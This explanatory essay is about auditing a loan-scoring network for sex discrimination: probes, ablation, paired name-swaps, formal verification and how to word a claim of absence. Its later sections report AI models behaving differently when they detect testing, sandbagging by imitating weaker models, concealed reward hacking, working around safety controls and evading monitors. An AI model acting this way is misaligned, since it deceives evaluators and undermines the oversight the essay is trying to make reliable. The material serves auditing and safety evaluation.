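With two activations, h = (3, 1), and w = (0.6, 0.8), the product w · h is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08), and the new product is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. Subtracting the component along w makes the product zero for every application, so the original probe can no longer distinguish women from men.

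The auditor then compares the network's decisions with and without the deletion. Researchers often read a large change as evidence that the network used the feature and no change as evidence that it didn't. They also delete random directions to see how much damage any deletion of that size would do.

Some mistakes can make the test's result meaningless. The auditor has to delete the direction from the same activations that the probe read, and software for some networks makes this easy to get wrong. Rescaling the activations to vary equally before training the probe can also cause a problem. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives extra weight to activations that barely vary, so the direction can be one in which the network's activations hardly differ between inputs. *Refit the Probe* describes a network where this happened. Deleting the direction reduced the network's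 accuracy by 0.02%, but a more thorough removal eliminated almost all of it.

### A deleted feature that a new probe can find

The main experiments in *Refit the Probe* used small networks trained to track a property of a sequence as they read it. In one task, the network had to report at each step whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s, and in another, how many brackets were open. The probes predicted the same answers the networks had to give, so the networks certainly needed the probed feature. This makes the experiments a good positive control for ablation.

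Ablation gave misleading results on the odd-or-even task and a third task about reordering objects. Deleting the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%, so an auditor would have concluded that they barely used the feature, even though they needed it.

The researcher found the reason by training a new probe on the altered activations. The deletion had disabled the original probe but left the information in the activations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In one network, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it, and in another it was 1.000 both times.

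Deleting the direction a probe reads can miss a feature the network uses, as an example with two activations shows. Let y be 1 for women and −1 for men, and suppose the layer stores it twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, then w = (1, 0) and the deletion leaves h′ = (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network's decisions change if the later layers read the first copy, but not if they read only the second, in which case the auditor wrongly concludes that the network ignores sex.

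If a network holds two perfect copies of a feature, an ordinary probe would give them equal weight, and deleting the probe's direction would remove both. In a real network, one copy is likely to be noisier, so the probe gives more weight to the cleaner one, and deleting its direction leaves part of the signal in place.

*Refit the Probe* concludes that neither a large nor a near-zero effect shows whether the network needed the feature. The near-zero effect is more misleading for an auditor. In the example, a large effect correctly shows that the network was reading the first copy, but not that it would have failed without any information about sex. In a real case of this kind, one network lost almost a third of its accuracy after the deletion, while a new probe could still read the number of open brackets perfectly.

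### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

A more thorough method repeats the deletion. The auditor trains a probe, deletes its direction, and trains another probe on what is left, repeating these steps until no new linear probe beats chance. The auditor then deletes all the collected directions at once while the network runs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing, named for the network's loss of the feature.

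Removing dozens of directions can damage a network whatever they contain. The auditor therefore also removes the same number of random directions and compares the losses. *Refit the Probe* reports each loss relative to chance:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On a yes-or-no task, a fall from 99% to 64% is a relative loss of 35/49, or about 0.71.

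This reversed the earlier result. On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while the loss from random removal was at most 0.04. Fully removing the feature typically meant removing well over half of the layer's 128 directions, and for many networks removing 100 was not enough.

The researcher repeated the test on two pretrained language models, Pythia and Mamba, after further training on the odd-or-even task. Pythia's relative loss was 0.71 and Mamba's was 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random removal. Deleting a single direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer.

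These figures are rough. Each is an average over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The removal was also incomplete. Even with as many as 256 of the 768 directions removed, new probes were right 54% of the time on Pythia and 64% on Mamba, compared with 50% by chance. Complete removal would probably have worsened the results more. The random comparison is necessary because, on the bracket task, removing 256 random directions worsened Pythia's result by 0.42.

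### Removal that damages other features

Iterative removal can also make a fair network appear to use a feature it does not use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to features that merely correlate with its target, even when the target's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those correlated features as well.

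Suppose one activation in the loan network is an applicant's income relative to the cutoff, c, and another is the applicant's sex, s, which is again 1 for women and −1 for men. The network approves anyone whose first activation is above zero and ignores the second. Women in the sample earn less on average, so the probe for sex gives income a negative weight, with w = (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting out w changes the first activation from c to 0.64c + 0.48s.

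Before the deletion, the network approves a woman and a man who both have an income score of 0.5. Afterwards, the woman's first activation is 0.80 and the man's is −0.16, so the network rejects him. An auditor who only counted changed decisions would report that the network had been using sex, when the deletion introduced that dependence.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the feature in question. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted feature was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Removing that feature should have made no difference, but whenever it correlated with the right answer in the data used for removal, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have falsely concluded that the classifier relied on those words.

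Stopping the removal earlier can be worse. In an artificial task, a classifier that had not used sentence length became sensitive to it partway through. By the time its accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points.

Comparing the loss with that from removing random directions doesn't reveal this problem. Random directions will mostly miss the income feature, so removing them does little harm, and the damage from removing the probe's directions looks specific to sex. The problem matters less in *Refit the Probe*, where the probed feature was the answer itself, than it would in the loan audit.

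The auditor can reduce the damage by training the probes on women and men with similar incomes, debts and job histories. Running the same removal on the clean copies from the positive control also helps. If their decisions change as much as those of the bank's network, the change is not evidence of the forbidden rule.

The choice of measurement also matters. If the network penalises women, removing the sex feature should narrow the gap between paired applications that differ only in names and pronouns. In the income example, removing it created a large gap where there had been none, which is the opposite of what the forbidden rule predicts.

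### When ablation changes nothing

A careful ablation can still have no effect on a network that follows the forbidden rule, because iterative removal with linear probes can leave a copy of the feature that only a nonlinear probe can read. One of the small networks in *Refit the Probe* may be an example. After the researcher had removed 23 directions, a new linear probe was right only 51.4% of the time, yet the network still did the odd-or-even task as well as before. The researcher removed the directions at the last layer, so no later layer could have recovered the answer from elsewhere, and the answer presumably survived in a nonlinear form. Using nonlinear probes for the removal doesn't fully solve this, because hiding a feature from one such probe may not hide it from another.

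The auditor may also have ablated the wrong layer by choosing the one where the probe works best. In the pretrained models, that was never the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. On the bracket task, Mamba's best layer for probing was its last, where the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.67 percentage points, while a deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3 points.

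Similarly, if the auditor removes information about the applicant's sex only at the last token of an application, later layers can often retrieve it from the tokens of the first name.

How well an individual activation separates the classes is also an unreliable guide to whether the network uses it. *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that removing the most selective activations from four image networks caused only small losses in performance, and only in some cases. An activation's selectivity and average size together predicted the loss better than selectivity alone.

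Finally, other parts of the network may make up for the part that the auditor removed. Méloux and colleagues describe a 2023 finding, known as the hydra effect, in which removing apparently important components left a model's behaviour unchanged. More generally, a network can have several routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own.

Suppose the loan network takes five points off an application if either of two routes indicates that the applicant is a woman, one starting from the first name and the other from a pronoun. If a woman's application contains both clues, blocking either route alone leaves the penalty in place, and only blocking both removes it. An auditor who tested the routes separately would conclude that neither affects the score. Testing combinations soon requires many runs, since a 40-layer network has 780 pairs of layers and 9,880 groups of three.

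### A second kind of false "no rule"

An audit that includes ablation can therefore miss the forbidden rule because the probe fails to detect the feature for sex, or because the probe detects it but the ablation wrongly suggests that the network doesn't use it. The second error is easier to believe, because the auditor has found the feature and tested it.

"Found but not used" should reassure the bank more when the ablation is more sensitive. In the earlier example, the probe detects sex in 95% of networks with the rule and 80% of those without it, and the prior probability of the rule is 10%. Suppose ablation wrongly indicates use in 5% of the networks that lack the rule but encode sex. The table shows the probability of the rule after each outcome at different sensitivities, where sensitivity is how often ablation detects use when the probe has found sex in a network with the rule.

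| Outcome | Ablation detects use 40% of the time | Ablation detects use 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds sex, ablation changes decisions | 51% | 70% |
| Probe finds sex, ablation changes nothing | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Probe finds nothing | 2.7% | 2.7% |

A positive result from even the weaker ablation is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, which would raise the probability only from 10% to 12%. But a negative result from that ablation leaves the auditor's estimate close to the original 10%.

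Training a new probe after the deletion can reveal some of these failures with little compute. If the new probe can still predict sex, the auditor should treat the lack of any effect as a failed ablation, not as evidence that the network ignores sex. If the new probe fails, the auditor still doesn't know how often the ablation misses a rule that works through a nonlinear copy of the feature or a second route. The best available way to estimate this is to run the whole procedure, including the ablation, on copies of the network with the planted rule and count how often their penalty against women shrinks.

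## Supporting and wording a claim of absence

The bank needs to know whether being a woman lowers an applicant's score, and the auditor can test much of that without a probe. The bank doesn't need to know where its network stores an applicant's sex.

### Changing the applicant's sex and comparing scores

Pairs of applications that differ only in name and pronouns can supply labels for a probe, and they can also test the network directly. The auditor subtracts the man's score from the woman's in each pair, without having to guess which feature the network would use or which layer holds it. If the network always gives the same text the same score, each pair shows whether changing the name and pronouns changes the score for that one application.

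Pairs also need far fewer applicants to reach a given precision. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across applicants, while the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 1,000 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.03 points. Comparing 1,000 women with 1,000 different men gives a standard error of 0.67 points, and matching the precision of the pairs would take about 450,000 women and 450,000 men. That comparison would also mix the effect of sex with differences in income and debt.

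The average difference could be zero even if the network had learned a rule, such as taking four points from women in mostly male jobs and giving four points to women in mostly female ones. The auditor should therefore also look at the largest differences and compare them across jobs and types of loan.

These pairs still miss rules that work through proxies, which need their own pairs, and rules that apply only to types of loans the auditor didn't test.

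A network may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

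Developers report related problems. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

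A large language model reading loan applications might detect that it is being tested, although a small network trained only to score loans has no obvious way to do so. The auditor can make detection less likely by starting from real applications, changing only a few words, and mixing the original and edited versions separately into the bank's ordinary traffic.

### Proving it for every allowed input

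If the network is small enough, the auditor can use formal verification, which gives stronger evidence than sampling. It either proves mathematically that no allowed pair of inputs breaks the rule or finds a pair that does.

Consider a toy network with two hidden units, each of which outputs zero whenever its input is negative:

score = max(0, x − 4) − 5·max(0, x + s − 12)

Here x is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, and s is 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose the bank allows incomes up to $100,000, so x is at most 10. Then x + s is at most 11, so the second unit always outputs zero and sex can't affect the score. This proof covers every allowed applicant, including combinations that no sample would contain.

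The proof depends on the allowed range, though. At an income of $115,000, a man scores 7.5 and a woman scores 7.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 5. If the bank starts accepting such applicants, it needs a new proof, and the attempt would fail because these scores differ.

In *Fairify* (2023), Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan applied this idea to 25 networks collected from practice. They tested the networks for individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, receive the same treatment. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions. Within a small region, many units always output zero, like the second unit in the toy network, so the method can remove them and pass a simpler network to an automatic solver. For each region, the solver proves that the network meets the requirement, finds a pair of applicants for whom it does not, or runs out of time.

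Size is the main obstacle. Each hidden unit of this type is either on or off, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in *Reluplex* (2017), which also verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, a considerable advance at the time. Later tools handle much larger image networks, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to one particular image don't affect the output, which is a much smaller task than proving something about every possible loan application.

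Because the loan network reads text, the auditor would also have to define mathematically which pairs of letters differ only in the applicant's sex. The proof would be trivial for a simpler network that received only income, debts and job history, because sex isn't one of its inputs, but that network could still penalise career breaks. Formal verification covers untested inputs, but it proves only the rule that the auditor wrote down.

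### Why failing a test doesn't prove inability

The bank might want to make the stronger claim that its network can't distinguish women from men. Someone could test this by asking a language model to guess each applicant's sex from the employer's letter. If its guesses are no better than chance, the model may be unable to infer sex from the letter, or it may encode the applicant's sex without reporting it.

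Mahran proves that behaviour alone can't show that a model is unable to tell two inputs apart, unless the model is performing as well as it can. The theory describes any model or evaluator by which inputs it can distinguish. If a model can't distinguish two inputs, it must answer them in the same way, and it will get one wrong whenever no single answer is right for both. Good performance on such inputs therefore proves that the model can distinguish them. Poor performance doesn't by itself prove that it can't, because a model that can distinguish them may still give the same answer to both.

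An evaluator who sees only replies can't distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly, because both give the same replies to every question, however hard. In Mahran's idealised test, an evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly accuse every model that is honestly weaker than the evaluator, and would miss a stronger one that presents itself as the evaluator's equal.

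The theorem shows that a suitable imitation exists, but not that a real model can compute it. The model would also have to know how the weaker one would behave. Mahran discusses published evidence that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose sandbagging, because the noise disrupts the concealment. Even so, a safety argument based only on a model's behaviour has to assume that the model cooperated, and its writers should state that assumption.

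The bank has no need to claim inability, since a network that can identify women breaks the rule only if this affects their scores.

### When another monitor helps

An auditor can also examine activations, which a model may control less well than its replies. But a linear probe gives the same output for many different activations, so it can't prove absence either. Mahran shows that adding a monitor lets the group distinguish more cases only if the new monitor separates at least one pair of cases that none of the existing monitors separate.

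The same logic applies to tests that distinguish between possible networks. Suppose the bank's network could be any of the four in this table. Each test makes a change and checks whether it lowers scores unfairly.

| Network | First name-swap test | Second name-swap test | Career-break test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | No | No | No |
| Penalises women's names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalises career breaks unfairly | No | No | Yes |
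| Penalises both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither name-swap test can distinguish the fair network from the one that penalises career breaks, however many names the second test uses. The career-break test alone can't distinguish the fair network from the one that penalises names, but together with either name-swap test it identifies all four networks.

This criterion treats each monitor as perfectly consistent. Real probes make random errors, so a second probe for the same signal can still help by confirming the first. But an auditor with time for one more test should usually choose one that could succeed for a different reason.

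An evaluator can also check monitors against one another. Mahran shows that a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, can use it to hide only the distinctions that every other source misses. This holds if the evaluator checks that the sources agree and the model can't influence the others. A bank that wrote its own explanations of the network's decisions would face the same limit if the auditor compared those explanations with swapped applications.

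### How far internal access replaces data or computation

The auditor has to decide whether to ask the bank for more applications, more computing power or more access to the network's internals. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each helped in their simulated audits.

Goyal and colleagues audited small classifiers with only five inputs to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Revealing the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They think this is because the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs, so the main limit is the number of outputs the auditor has. The same should be true of audits that swap applicants' sexes, since these also compare outputs.

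Access was much harder to replace when the auditor had to check whether a developer had answered honestly. In this simulation, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input. If the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, the AUC for detecting these substitutions stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data and computation. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. An auditor who sends paired applications to the bank and receives only decisions is therefore relying heavily on the bank's honesty, and would be safer running the network personally.

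For detecting language models' lies, access to hidden layers could replace a lot of data. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the AUC averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, it reached 0.98. At 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 to the AUC.

This exchange worked only for the type of lie used in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on new types. More training data often made the results on new types slightly worse. An auditor who wants to report that unfamiliar forms of a rule are absent probably needs more varied examples, and neither deeper access nor more data of the same kind is a good substitute.

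### How published audits report finding nothing

AI developers regularly publish negative findings about their models, and these differ a good deal in how much they let a reader infer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model receives a list of activations and describes it in words. A second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often reveal what the audited model was representing, but they also contain invented details.

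Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They examined the tool's descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description showed such a belief. More than 5% of responses were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the tool flagged two of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

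The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they tested whether their measure changed when the belief should have changed. Pushing the activations towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. These are useful positive controls, but they don't show how often the measure misses awareness that arises naturally.

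One evaluation suggests that the tool misses a fair amount. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the tool detected it. Checking 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long can easily miss a short passage. If 2% of the tokens revealed the suspicion, a sample of 50 would miss it 36% of the time. But sampling wasn't the only problem, because the tool didn't detect the suspicion even in tokens next to where the model voiced it.

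The researchers also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent using the tool could discover this cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. The agent's tool read a layer just before the middle of the network. Versions that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits that resulted from the scoring system, but never the system itself. The tool for Opus 4.6 also read a layer two-thirds of the way through, so the success on Haiku isn't a matched control for a negative result on Opus.

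Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the tool can detect unspoken awareness, and they recommend using its scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. Given its misses on the blackmail scenario, they are right not to claim that Opus 4.6 was unaware wherever the tool found nothing.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have to summarise many such searches. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "did not find any instances of sandbagging". This wording is better than "the model does not sandbag" because it limits the finding to what the monitoring caught. The monitoring did catch the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, so it can detect some rare misbehaviour.

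However, the executive summary doesn't estimate how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging, which leaves no visible reason for a mistake and may be much harder to spot. Anthropic also reports there that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the same "did not find" statement is weaker evidence of absence for this model than for its predecessors.

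Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic calls a result inconclusive. A version of the model without safeguards scored high on an exercise in running influence campaigns, but the exercise used simulated people and had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. Developers could also call a negative result inconclusive when nobody has shown that the test could have come out positive.

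Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 defines a negative result more carefully. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rated the evidence for various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means a state is "absent from the readouts", though it may still be present in the model. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a 6 or higher for test awareness, meaning the awareness seemed to affect a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

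These details come from cheema (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't tell how far to discount a clean result on the other tests. The scores also don't measure how often the tools would miss awareness that was there.

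A dispute about the same card shows why the size of the effect matters. Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not speed up its AI research by a factor of two. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points to an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Much as in an equivalence test, the interval would have to end below two to support Anthropic's statement with confidence, but it extends to 2.28. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluator METR's estimate of about 1.9 concerned a newer internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. METR was more cautious on a different question, saying it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

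The most thorough public criticism of an absence claim concerns an older model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm covertly only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

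Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on the company's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use. They also found no proof that the model hadn't sandbagged. The main text of their review doesn't mention running the tests on a model known to have the abilities and to be hiding them, which would be the natural positive control.

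The reviewers also questioned whether the abilities were necessary. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, so they weaken the claim that ordinary oversight stops anyone without exceptional stealth from causing severe harm, though they don't show that a scheming model could do the same. The loan auditor makes a similar mistake by assuming that a network must represent sex to discriminate.

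Barrett and colleagues compared how likely the evidence would be if each claim were true or false, but they published verbal ratings instead of likelihood ratios. They thought the numbers would be too subjective, partly because the tests overlapped. That is a fair objection to putting a probability on a frontier model's intentions, but it is weaker for a loan network, because the auditor can plant the rule in copies of the network and count how often the audit finds it.

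They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They applied the stricter standard for deployment, so their criticism may be harsher than a research paper deserves. But it shows that readers need to know what a claim is for, which system it covers and how long it remains valid.

### A complete finding for the loan network

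Suppose again that the bank removes first names, so that only pronouns in the employers' letters state an applicant's sex. The bank wants to announce that "the network does not use sex". That claim covers every possible application and every way of using sex, and it gives the reader no idea how thoroughly anyone checked.

The auditor begins with direct tests, swapping the pronouns in 2,500 personal-loan applications. The woman's version scores an average of 0.01 points lower than the man's on a 100-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.03 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The bank and the auditor had agreed that an average penalty of 0.5 points would matter. The decision differs in six pairs, with three favoring the woman and three favoring the man. No woman's version scores three or more points below the man's, so with 95% confidence, a penalty that large affects fewer than 0.12% of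 such applications.

The auditor also makes 1,000 pairs for each of two agreed proxies, career breaks and part-time work. Neither lowers scores by more than the limit the bank and auditor had set together from repayment records.

Next, the auditor uses probes to look for rules that these pairs might not trigger, such as one that applies only to business loans. The auditor trains a linear probe at the last token in each of the 40 layers, chooses the best layer on a second set of applications, and tests that layer's probe on 4,000 more. All the letters contain pronouns, and the women and men have similar jobs and incomes. The AUC is 0.51, with a 90% interval from 0.495 to 0.525. A test of this size would detect an AUC of 0.523 about 80% of the time.

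Finally, a colleague plants the forbidden rule in 60 copies of the network, each with a penalty of three points, and prepares 20 clean copies. The auditor runs the whole audit on all 80 without knowing which is which. One clean copy is wrongly flagged. Before the audit, the auditor had given the rule a 10% probability, divided among three forms of it.

| Form of the rule | Probability before the audit | Planted copies found | Probability after finding nothing |
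|---|---|---|---|
| Affects personal loans directly | 5% | 20 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Affects only business loans | 2% | 12 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Works through proxies | 3% | 16 of 20 | 0.8% |
| Any of these | 10% | 48 of 60 | 2.1% |

To calculate the last column, the auditor estimates each detection rate by assuming that all rates were equally likely before testing. This means adding one to the number found and two to the number tested, so 12 of 20 becomes 13/22, or 59%. By this estimate, the audit would miss 41% of rules that affect only business loans, which contributes 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.0082. The three forms together contribute 0.0173. The fair networks contribute 0.90 × 20/22 = 0.818, and 0.0173 / (0.0173 + 0.818) is 2.1%.

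The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague swapped pronouns to confirm that those copies had the rule, and the auditor found it the same way. The copies with rules for business loans are a harder test, since only the probe could reveal those rules.

The auditor can now write a finding that others can check:

> The auditor found no evidence that the March version of the network lowers applicants' scores because they are women. Swapping the pronouns in 2,500 personal-loan applications changed scores by an average of 0.01 points, with a 90% interval well inside the agreed limit of 0.5. Pairs testing career breaks and part-time work showed no penalty above the agreed limits. Linear probes at the last token, chosen from all 40 layers and tested on 4,000 matched applications, did not detect the applicant's sex. They had an 80% chance of detecting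 a signal with an AUC of 0.523. The auditor ran the same audit on 60 copies trained to penalise women by three points, directly or through proxies, and detected the rule in 48. The audit also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean copies. The auditor estimates a 2% probability that the network has the rule, down from 10% before the audit. If the audit detects rules learned from past decisions only half as often as planted ones, the probability is about 7%. The auditor did not swap pronouns in business-loan applications, use nonlinear probes or test combinations of proxies. The finding no longer applies if the bank retrains the network or uses it for other kinds of loan.

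A reader who disagrees with the auditor's starting probability can redo the calculation. Someone who started at 50% for the rule, divided in the same proportions between its forms, would end at 16% instead of 2%, and might reasonably ask for more work before the bank keeps using the network.

The table also suggests that this work should test business loans, because rules limited to them began as the least likely form and now account for almost half of the remaining probability. If the auditor also swapped pronouns in business loans and found all 20 of the relevant planted copies that way, with no extra false alarms, another clean result would lower the total to about 1.2%. Adding more personal loans would hardly change the total.

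For a press release, the bank could summarize this in one sentence: "An auditor swapped the sex of applicants in 2,500 personal-loan applications and found no meaningful difference in their scores, but has not yet run this test on business loans."
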